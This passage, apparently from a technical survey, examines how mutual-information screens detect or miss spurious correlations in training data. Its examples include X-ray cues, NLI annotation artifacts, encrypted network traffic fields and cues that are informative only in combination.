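| Test set | 10% | 0.53 | 0.19 |

In the pooled training data, colour scores about twice as high as digit shape. Colour's score is even higher in the test data, so someone who compared only the scores might think that colour had become more reliable.

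In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), an ordinary neural network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set. A model that ignored colour could get 75% on both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduce the problem to two yes/no inputs, shape and colour, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). The predictor with the lowest squared error on the training data follows colour whenever the two inputs disagree, and it is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal.

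The same happens with real text. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether readers would vote a clothing review helpful. They set the threshold for "helpful" so that most positive reviews in the training data were unhelpful and most negative ones were helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness agreed only 30% of the time. As they raised this agreement rate in the test data, accuracy fell steeply, and at 80% the ordinary classifier did worse than chance.

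A screen should therefore report the table of counts next to the score, or at least how often each value of the cue occurs with each label. This takes no extra work and lets readers see a reversal once they have a second dataset to compare.

### Informative, causal and stable

A mutual information screen measures only whether a feature is informative, which discussions of spurious features often confuse with whether it is causal or stable. A feature is informative if it has mutual information with the label in a given dataset. It is causal if changing it would change the label. It is stable if its relation to the label stays the same across the environments that matter, such as hospitals, countries or years.

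Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates information from causation with a toy model of restaurant reviews. Every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the description. Now let pizza reviews be mostly positive and sushi reviews mostly negative, so that the four combinations have these probabilities:

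- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: (1 − α)/4 each

With α = 0.8, food and sentiment agree 90% of the time, as in the X-ray table. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment, a property Eisenstein calls counterfactual invariance. The food is informative about sentiment but doesn't cause it, and α could plausibly be negative for another group of reviewers.

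A feature that affects the label can also have zero mutual information with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative reviews say "wasn't delicious" and half say "was disappointing". "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, so both score zero, even though changing either word would flip the sentiment.

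Gardner and colleagues hold that in language-understanding tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Eisenstein objects that "pizza" and "amazing" are different cases, even if both predict a positive review equally well, because it is much easier to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza than one who uses "amazing" as a criticism. A feature must carry some information about the label to be spuriously correlated with it, but deciding whether an informative feature is spurious takes knowledge of the language and the task.

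*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds a middle category of features that people call spurious even though the label partly depends on them. Negation is a good candidate because it affects whether one sentence contradicts another. However, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradictions in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. Predictions should therefore be allowed to change when somebody adds a "not", but the strength of the association in such a dataset should not be trusted.

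#### Non-causal features can be stable and useful

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. The brightness of the night predicts the tidal range because both depend on the phase of the moon. Shining a lamp on the sea won't move the tide, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. But the correlation is stable, and a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

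Bell and Wang also looked at what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". Very few of the papers they reviewed defined it causally. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a human wouldn't use, or that caused social harm. The moonlight passes at least the test of working on new data. A screen can't show which of these standards to use.

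Symptoms are the important case in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education and similar subjects. They used research literature and expert advice to judge which features were causes of the label and which were effects. When the label was diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They then tested the models on a population they hadn't trained on, such as a different racial group. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were more accurate on the new population than models with only the causal features. In tasks that had features that were effects of the label, adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy on the new population.

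Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, found that many of the non-causal features in three of these datasets had nearly the same relation to the label across populations, which may explain why they helped. In a small simulation, they generated an outcome from one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better when the non-causal relations stayed as they were in training, and the model with only the causal feature performed better when those relations changed sign.

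The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict causal theory, which gives guarantees against the worst possible shift. The shifts in their tasks were apparently much milder. Someone screening a dataset has to judge which kind of shift to expect. In the X-ray example, a move to a new hospital is a severe shift for the token and a mild one for the white patch.

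#### Causal features can be unstable

A cause can stop being predictive even though it works the same way. Suppose exposure to a chemical raises the risk of an illness from 10% to 90%, but only in people who carry a certain gene. If half of a population is exposed, the mutual information between exposure and illness is 0.53 bits when everyone carries the gene and zero when no one does, although the biology is the same in both cases. Under causal theory, only the relation between the label and all its causes together is guaranteed to be stable, and a dataset with no column for the gene omits one of those causes.

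Missing causes may be common in practice. Machlanski and colleagues found that the features whose relation to the label changed the most included several that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data. They suggest that either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables interfered.

#### A definition that needs a second dataset

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature by comparing training with deployment. Translated into conditional mutual information, its two conditions are:

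I(spurious; Y | core) > 0 in training

I(spurious; Y | core) = 0 in deployment

Screening the training set alone therefore can't show whether a feature is spurious, because the second condition concerns other data. The definition also seems slightly too narrow. It excludes colour in Colored MNIST, which still carries information about the label in the test set, even though the relationship is reversed there and a reversed cue does more damage than a useless one.

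### Does conditioning on other variables help?

If the dataset has a column for the hospital, one can compute how much information the token adds once the hospital is known. In the example above, it adds zero bits. Every picture from one hospital has a token and no picture from the other does, so the token can't distinguish between pictures from the same hospital. However, a conditional score of zero isn't enough to conclude that a cue is spurious.

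A conditional score of zero doesn't show that a cue is spurious. Suppose the cue is a ventilator instead of the token, one hospital ventilates all its patients and the other none, and the ventilators cause the extra pneumonia. The ventilator is constant within each hospital, so its conditional score is also zero, even though it causes the whole difference between the hospitals. The counts for cue, label and hospital are the same in both cases, so adding hospital as a third variable can't distinguish the spurious cue from the causal one. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use the general form of this example to show that conditional mutual information doesn't measure causal strength. They accept plain mutual information as such a measure if the influence of X on Y is the only link between the two, but a screen can't establish that.

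Conditioning can also create associations. Suppose that half the people in a town have pneumonia and, independently, half have a broken leg. The hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the two. In the town as a whole, a broken leg carries no information about pneumonia. Among admitted patients, everyone without a broken leg has pneumonia, but only half of those with a broken leg do, so knowing whether a patient has a broken leg gives about 0.25 bits of information about pneumonia. Averaged over people inside and outside the hospital, I(leg; pneumonia | admission) is about 0.19 bits.

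Admission is a common effect of the two conditions, and knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. When the curator discarded bedridden patients without pneumonia, inclusion in the dataset became a common effect of posture and diagnosis. Anyone who analyses the remaining images conditions on inclusion, even unintentionally. Veitch and colleagues give an example from text. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, a mention of him in a review makes genre informative about the rating, even if the two were unrelated beforehand.

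Conditioning on every available variable isn't safe. Conditioning on a common cause removes a misleading association, conditioning on a common effect adds one, and conditioning on a step between cause and label hides a real influence. Choosing the right variables requires knowing the causal structure, which the exercise was meant to reveal.

Veitch and colleagues found the same dependence when they tried to make classifiers ignore an irrelevant attribute. If the text causes the label, for example when readers vote on a review, and a common cause links the attribute and the label, the predictions should be independent of the attribute. If the label causes the text, for example when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the predictions should be independent of the attribute only among examples with the same label. The two requirements are generally incompatible. In one experiment where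 the label caused the text, enforcing the wrong requirement made the classifiers more sensitive to the attribute.

Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, condition on the label to measure how much a trained network has encoded about a bias such as gender. They justify this with a causal diagram that they assume. Even if the diagram is correct, a screen can't use this method, because the screen scores cues against the label.

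Tests of independence can still help. In the broken leg example, there is no association in the town but a clear one among those admitted, a pattern that a common cause would not normally produce. Causal discovery algorithms search for such patterns, but on Nastl and Hardt's tasks they either failed to run or picked variables that predicted no better than those the experts selected.

### What evidence could separate the cases?

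#### Data from several environments

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a classifier for cows and camels that learns to recognise pastures and deserts. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the variation suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. They point out that researchers routinely destroy this evidence by shuffling data from different sources together. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, for example, came from different groups of writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared the dataset mixed them. A screen should therefore run separately on each source before anyone pools the data.

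Reversals are not the only problem with comparing mutual information between sources, because the score also depends on how common the cue is. Suppose that flu raises the risk of pneumonia from 10% to 90% everywhere, but that only 5% of the patients at a second hospital had flu. Flu's score there is about 0.12 bits instead of 0.53, although its effect is the same. For a cause, it makes more sense to compare how often the label follows each value of the cue.

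When a feature is an effect of the label, the right comparison between hospitals is how often the feature appears given the label. If only 5% of patients at the second hospital have pneumonia, the white patch still appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. But only 32% of patients with a patch now have pneumonia, compared with 90% at the first hospital. Someone who compared the 32% with the 90% would wrongly conclude that the patch had become an unreliable sign of pneumonia.

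A spurious cue can look stable even in a careful comparison of two hospitals if both share the same accident, for instance because they bought the same scanner. Kamath and colleagues prove that a few training environments are generally not enough to determine which relations will hold across a much broader range. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, likewise observe that the available sources typically aren't enough to identify the stable features.

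A few labelled examples from the place of use can help decide whether to keep a feature. Kostin and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that is moved from one population to another with different skin tones. Genetic predisposition and sun exposure should remain valid predictors. One symptom varies with skin tone, and another may or may not have the same relation to cancer in the new population. Dropping the uncertain symptom is cautious but may discard useful information. They show that a small sample from the new population can identify the better model if the candidates' accuracies differ by more than roughly one divided by the number of new examples. Below that difference, no method can reliably choose the better one.

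#### Interventions

An intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. If staff placed the tokens at random, their association with pneumonia would disappear, because the hospital would no longer determine who gets one. But randomly assigning flu vaccinations would change how many people got pneumonia.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their program receives many measurements and has to find out which of them its actions affect. A hidden factor influences both the program's actions and an irrelevant measurement. If both follow the factor closely, while a measurement that the actions do affect is noisy, the irrelevant measurement has higher mutual information with the actions. With plausible values for the noise, the irrelevant measurement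 carries about 1.26 bits of information about the action, and the affected one carries about 0.54 bits.

Their solution is to choose actions at random for a while and record which measurements respond. In the hardest version of a simulated running task, a program using the measurements selected this way earned an average reward of 436, close to the 472 it earned with the correct list. The average reward was 33 when measurements were selected by mutual information and 62 when they were selected by conditional mutual information. A simulated robot can try random actions freely, but nobody can randomly assign pneumonia to patients, so for most datasets the intervention can only be imagined.

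#### Knowing how people collected the data

For many cues, asking the people who made the dataset is quickest. The questions differ for each cue, even though all five cues in the X-ray example have the same score.

| Cue | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Recent flu | Does preventing flu also prevent pneumonia? |
| White patch | Does pneumonia produce the patch equally often at other hospitals? |
| Metal token | Who decides which pictures get a token, and why? |
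| Lying down | Which images did the curator leave out? |
| Antibiotic prescription | Did the doctor write it before or after the diagnosis? |

Selection is the hardest to check afterwards because the evidence is in the rejected images, which are no longer in the dataset. If the curator keeps a count of those images by posture and diagnosis, others can reconstruct the original table and see that the association was absent from the archive.

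## What have such screens found in text and network traffic?

Text and network traffic are easier to screen than film posters because nobody has to annotate the features first. A program can count the words in a sentence or read the fields in a packet header. Researchers have therefore ranked tens of thousands of words and hundreds of packet fields by how strongly each is associated with the label.

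### Words that give away the answer

The best-known findings come from natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, has about 550,000 training pairs. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset, repeated the procedure with premises from many genres.

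Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though each label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise. The classifier labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%.

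To find the words responsible, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log₂ ( p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm inside the formula for mutual information, which averages it over every combination of feature value and label. PMI scores one combination at a time, so it shows which label a word goes with. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions has the maximum PMI with that label, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. A word that is equally common under all three labels has a PMI of zero with each.

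Negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" marked contradictions. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and neutral ones tended to add details like "tall", "sad" and "favorite". The crowd workers had apparently found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. The instructions may have helped, since their example of a true sentence for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors".

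Hypothesis length also carried information about the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. The best one correctly labeled 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, but only 72.7% of the others. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the second group contains only examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using more than the same give-away words.

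### Rare words and common words

PMI doesn't account for how often a word occurs. A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, gets the same 1.58 bits as one that appears in a thousand contradictions and nowhere else. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts. The first word then has counts of 100, 100 and 101 for the three labels, and its PMI drops to about 0.01 bits, while the second word's only drops to 1.34 bits. But 100 is arbitrary, and a different number would give a different ranking.

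Gardner and colleagues replaced PMI with a significance test. For a word that occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with a given label, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, here one third. They tested all of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI at the 1% level. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and so raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word with 100 occurrences has to go with one label 57% of the time to exceed it. For a word with 100,000 occurrences, 34.1% is enough.

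The test flagged many more words than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words "for" and "to" had the two highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words seem to reflect the same writing habits, since "to" can introduce an invented purpose ("to catch a stick") and "there" can open a general statement.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives counts for two-word phrases in SNLI, and these show how much the choice of score matters. Román Jaimes started from local mutual information, which multiplies the PMI by the number of times the phrase and the label occur together. The table adds the other scores, calculated from the same counts assuming that the two remaining labels are equally common.

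| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (bits) | Local mutual information | z | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 1.37 | 3,097 | 68 | 0.006 |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.58 | 1,962 | 60 | 0.005 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.33 | 3,269 | 33 | 0.0015 |
| "nobody has" | 340 | 100% | 1.58 | 370 | 26 | 0.001 |

Local mutual information ranks "in the" first, although that phrase is of little concern. Román Jaimes fixed this by using the logarithm of the count. "Nobody is" then came first, and every phrase in the top fifteen occurred with the contradiction label at least 83% of the time. Ordinary mutual information avoids the problem because it also includes negative terms for the labels that "in the" occurs with less often than expected, and these cancel most of the positive term. For these four phrases it gives the same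 order as the z-test, because both take account of frequency as well as the strength of the association.

All the scores in the last column are tiny compared with the label entropy of 1.58 bits. None of the top five contradiction words in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. The hypothesis-only classifier did well because it could combine many such words.

### Should a single word ever predict the label?

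The test rests on Gardner and colleagues' claim that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They argue that meaning comes from the way words combine, since "amazing" can follow a "not" or be sarcastic. In what they call a competency problem, every word would have zero mutual information with the label. Any word that correlated significantly with the label would then be an artefact, and nobody would need to judge which words are legitimate.

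We can test this on Eisenstein's toy restaurant reviews. Suppose that reviewers write "wasn't" instead of "was" one time in ten, whatever they thought of the meal. Then 90% of positive reviews contain a favourable adjective such as "delicious", and so do 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). The adjective therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about whether a review is positive, even though nobody selected the reviews in a biased way. For that information to fall to zero, satisfied customers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein notes that a larger grammar requires more balances like this, so a dataset that satisfies them all will be extremely rare.

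Gardner and colleagues make an exception to their own claim. They also applied their test to the task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Some combinations of verb and preposition predicted the answer almost perfectly. Gardner and colleagues do not count one of these, "have" with "of", as an artefact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic expressions. This exception relies on knowledge of English, which their claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

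Negation is another difficulty for the claim. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* considers whether replacing a word would change the label, and whether adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the original label. Both are unlikely for a director's name in a film review. Replacing "not" is likely to change the label, but adding it to another example is unlikely to produce the original one. For example, if the premise is that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, the hypothesis that it "will not grow" is a contradiction, and one can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise without knowing whether "not" is there.

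Even in SNLI, some association between words and labels is probably natural. "An animal is outside" is true of more photographs than "A tall man is asleep", so general words would go with entailment to some extent even if the crowd workers had taken no shortcuts. Whether a word's association is statistically significant also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues show that any bias in how people choose examples becomes detectable with enough data, and a random quarter of SNLI has far fewer flagged words than the whole, so we can't compare datasets of different sizes by their number of flagged words.

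The claim is more convincing as a goal for test sets. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the aim is just to classify film reviews, and object to it only in a test of whether a machine understands language. A test set that can be solved one word at a time is a poor test of that ability, but this doesn't make each predictive word spurious.

### What more recent datasets contain

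Newer models still use the give-aways in SNLI. Román Jaimes trained a small pre-trained language model on the hypotheses alone and got 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the same model trained on both sentences. In a second experiment, a language model rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. "Nobody is" then occurred equally often with contradiction and entailment. The model trained on both sentences got 81.6% of these examples right, but both members of a pair right only 63.5% of the time.

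Those two figures imply that the model got exactly one member right in about 36% of pairs and got both wrong in well under 1%. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have got both wrong in about 3%. One would expect this pattern from a model that often gives the same answer to a hypothesis whatever the premise.

The same problem occurs when language models write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models from 2023 the instructions that the SNLI crowd workers had received. A classifier given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. A very simple classifier with only ten words as features exceeded 60% on each machine-written dataset but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

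GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by having people swim in a pool. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in the 133,629 training examples it generated, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions, so the word appears in about a third of all contradictions. Its mutual information with the label is roughly 0.15 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for "sleeping", the most frequent give-away word in the human-written hypotheses. A screen would have found this in seconds. Newer models may well write more varied sentences, but anyone who generates a dataset with a single prompt should check for such words.

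*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports the opposite result. Two language models scored between 77% and 88% when given both sentences, and between 21% and 29% when given only the hypothesis, which is below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The paper infers that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. This goes too far, because the models had not been trained on SEA-NLI hypotheses and so couldn't have learned the dataset's give-aways. Gururangan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their classifier on hypotheses from the data they were testing. A low score may also just mean that a model keeps answering "neutral" when it has no premise.

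#### Scoring groups of text features

*Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much information about the label is left in a text once a group of surface features, taken together, is known. The features are the proportion of punctuation, the proportion of very common words and, for tasks with two sentences, the overlap between them. The estimate is the difference in loss between a classifier trained on these features and one trained on the full text.

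By this measure, MultiNLI requires about 0.4 nats (0.58 bits) more information beyond the surface features than a dataset of paired Quora questions, where the task is to spot duplicates. The whole gap could come from the number of labels, because MultiNLI has three and the Quora dataset has two, and the difference between log₂ 3 and log₂ 2 is also 0.58 bits. The gap therefore doesn't show that MultiNLI has fewer shortcuts. Dividing by the label entropy, as in a ranking of single cues, would make the comparison fairer.

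### Fields in encrypted network traffic

Network operators want to know which application or activity produces a stream of data, for instance to spot malware. Encryption hides the contents of packets, but every packet still has readable headers, which contain the addresses of the two machines, port numbers that direct the packet to a particular program, and counters and settings. Classifiers that read the raw bytes of packets score very well on public datasets, but a high score doesn't show which bytes they use.

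Wang and colleagues built a screen for network traffic called BiasSeeker and applied it to 19 public datasets. The datasets are for classifying traffic that passes through a virtual private network (VPN), detecting malware and identifying applications. BiasSeeker extracts every field from every packet and converts it to a number. It removes constant fields and trivial ones, such as the packet's position in the recording, then ranks the rest by their adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the label. Experts examine only the top of the list and sort the suspicious fields into three categories.

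| Category | Examples | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked identifiers | Addresses, ports, server name | They can reveal the label because of how people collected or labelled the data |
| Relative artefacts | Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | Their absolute values identify a machine or a session |
| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksum, time to live | They depend on the network or on low-level bookkeeping |

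Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Other fields mattered more in particular tasks, such as the hardware address and the window size for malware, and sequence numbers and timestamps for applications.

#### Why ports score so high

A port number can predict an application without having much to do with it, because a computer typically picks a fairly arbitrary source port for each new connection. Every packet in that connection, or flow, then carries the same number. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* examined ISCXVPN2016, one of the VPN datasets that Wang and colleagues used. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred in no other application. A classifier that used only the two ports and the sequence number reached 93.3% accuracy.

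Wang and colleagues calculated the AMI packet by packet. Packets from the same flow are not independent, so arbitrary port numbers score too high unless one shuffles the labels by flow rather than by packet.

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one field of ISCXVPN2016 at a time and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight. When they kept each flow entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, instead of splitting packets at random, the score fell by 48 points for the destination port and 43 for the source port. Much of the score under the random split had come from recognising individual flows.

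#### Comparing absolute and relative values

A TCP sequence number counts the bytes sent in a connection, but it starts from an arbitrary value. Its leading digits often stay the same throughout the connection, so they can identify it much as a port does. The change from one packet to the next is the useful part because it reflects how much data a packet carried. Likewise, the difference between two timestamps gives the time between packets.

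Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the AMI twice, once for the raw field and once for a relative version:

ΔAMI = AMI(raw field, label) − AMI(relative field, label)

A large drop suggests that the raw field's association with the label came mainly from the starting value. The drop was largest for malware, especially for timestamps. It was smallest for VPN traffic, so the researchers concluded that sequence and acknowledgement numbers are not strong shortcuts in VPN data.

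#### Comparing two networks

For the task-agnostic fields, they used recordings of the same applications on two networks. One had a stable 100 Mbps connection, and the other had 10 Mbps, a delay of about 200 milliseconds and a packet loss of 2.5% to 5%. For each application, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distributions of a field's values on the two networks. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They then averaged the divergences over the applications.

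| Field | Average divergence between the networks |
|---|---|
| TCP window size | 2.36 |
| TCP flags | 0.53 |
| TCP length | 0.06 |
| IP length | 0.05 |

The window size is the amount of data a machine is prepared to receive, so it makes sense that it depends on the quality of the connection. Comparing the field between two environments, separately for each label, is among the more useful checks in the study. However, a large divergence doesn't show whether the field would still separate the applications on the new network. The checksum varied less between environments, but it was put in the same category because experts judged it irrelevant to the task.

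### What happened when researchers hid the fields

Wang and colleagues then hid suspicious fields on six datasets and measured how well two classifiers did without them. One was NetMamba, a neural network pre-trained on raw traffic, and the other was a decision tree. They replaced each field either with zeros or with random values. When they randomised addresses and ports, they kept them consistent within a flow. NetMamba's accuracy changed as follows:

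| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports: zeros | Addresses and ports: random | Server name: zeros | Server name: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7% | 92.1% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 83.1% | 78.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
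| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 25.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% |

Replacing the addresses and ports with zeros or random values lowered the accuracy of both NetMamba and the decision tree on all six datasets. But replacing the server name with zeros raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six, and random values raised it on two. Wang and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their statement that removing either kind of identifier consistently led to noticeable drops.

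Most of these increases are probably noise. The ISCXVPN2016 test sets contain about 600 flows each, so even an average over three runs is uncertain by most of a percentage point. The ten-point drop from randomizing addresses and ports is far too large to be noise.

The masking results also cast doubt on the conclusion about sequence numbers in VPN data. On SurfsharkVPN, replacing sequence and acknowledgement numbers with zeros reduced NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, a much larger drop than masking addresses and ports caused. On ISCXVPN2016, the other VPN dataset, the same change made almost no difference, so a finding about VPN traffic as a whole may not apply to a particular dataset.

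#### Hiding a field before or after training

The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on when the field is hidden. If it is hidden only after training, accuracy can fall both because the model relied on the field and because the input no longer looks like the training data. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, a network trained without addresses had an accuracy of 93.6%. Hiding ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers only at test time reduced this to 50.2%, but a network trained without those fields reached 91.1%.

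Yu and colleagues found the same on USTC-TFC2016. NetMamba's macro-F1 fell from 99.4% to 86.4% when they zeroed the addresses only in the test data, and returned to 99.4% after retraining. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports a substantial loss from randomising addresses at test time, but that loss probably also mixes the two effects.

The first kind of drop shows that a trained model uses the field. The second shows how much of the field's contribution the other fields cannot replace. Wang and colleagues describe masking as part of preparing the input data, so their drops are probably of the second kind and may understate how much the original model relied on the fields.

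#### Reliance and harm

None of these drops in accuracy shows that the fields do any harm. Wang and colleagues split the flows at random, so a drop without the addresses means only that the addresses were helping. Removing a sound feature would also lower accuracy, as blacking out the birds in the waterbird photographs would.

TCP window size differed most between the two networks, but replacing it with zeros changed NetMamba's accuracy by less than two points on every dataset. A field that contributes little to accuracy on the original network can still be risky on a new one.

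Wang and colleagues point out that addresses may be useful in an industrial network where the machines never change. They also consider that the server name may be a valid signal for identifying applications but is a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware authors can change it.

Measuring harm requires test data in which the association has changed. Yu and colleagues came closer to this by putting all flows started by the same machine in either the training set or the test set, so that the test set contained only unfamiliar machines. NetMamba's macro-F1 on ISCXVPN2016 was 72.6% when flows were split randomly and 23.6% when they were split by machine. On USTC-TFC2016 it fell from 98.7% to 75.4%. These drops can't be attributed entirely to the addresses, because a new machine may also run different software or use the same applications differently.

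Another of their experiments partly separates these explanations. They varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. Raising that share from none to all increased the accuracy of ET-BERT, another pre-trained network, by 32 points. When they masked the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports, the gain was only about 8 points, so roughly three quarters of the advantage of having seen the machines before came from these identifiers.

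## What does scoring each cue separately miss?

After BiasSeeker ranks the fields in a traffic dataset, experts examine only the top of the list. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a feature must have some association with the label, so I(X;Y) > 0, if a model exploits it as a shortcut, and that shortcuts should therefore appear among the top-ranked features. If both claims were right, a screen might raise false alarms but would never miss a shortcut among the features it scored.

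A cue that scores zero is independent of the label, so a model that uses it alone can't beat the best constant guess. But most models combine cues, and a cue that scores zero by itself can still be useful in combination with others. A useful cue that scores above zero may also still score low.

### Cues that only work together

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from each of two hospitals, and half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia. Every picture shows the hospital's name and the X-ray room's number. The first hospital sends its pneumonia patients to room 1 and everyone else to room 2. The second hospital does the opposite.

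| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 250 with pneumonia | 250 without |
| Second hospital | 250 without pneumonia | 250 with |

Half the patients in each room have pneumonia, so the room alone carries zero bits about the diagnosis. The hospital alone also carries zero bits. Together they determine the diagnosis, so they carry 1 bit. A patient has pneumonia if exactly one of the statements "first hospital" and "room 2" is true (an exclusive-or). A network that learned this rule could classify all 1,000 pictures correctly without using any information from the lungs, but it would fail as soon as a hospital reassigned its rooms.

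Eisenstein's reviews with "wasn't disappointing" have the same structure, except that the two words are part of the task, so core features can also end up at the bottom of a ranking. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a case where the core signal is an exclusive-or and a simple spurious cue competes with it, and proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, prioritises the spurious cue. A screen would rank the parts of the core signal last, and someone who used it to discard uninformative features would discard the ones the task depends on.

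In the hospital example, screening each source separately solves the problem, because the room scores a full bit within each hospital. That works only because one of the two cues is the source. Otherwise, one has to score combinations of cues. Forty cues form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and about 39 of the pairs would pass a test at the 5% level even if none were related to the label. Scoring pairs can still miss a shortcut. If three independent cues are each present half the time, and the label depends on whether an odd number of them is present, every single cue and every pair scores zero.

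Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) propose selecting features using three separate scores for each: its mutual information with the label, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. A feature like the X-ray room would then score low on mutual information and high on synergy.

#### The faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery algorithms usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal diagram makes them so, and never because influences happen to cancel out exactly. The hospital example violates this assumption. Pneumonia affects which room a patient goes to, but room and pneumonia are independent because the two hospitals' opposite policies cancel out.

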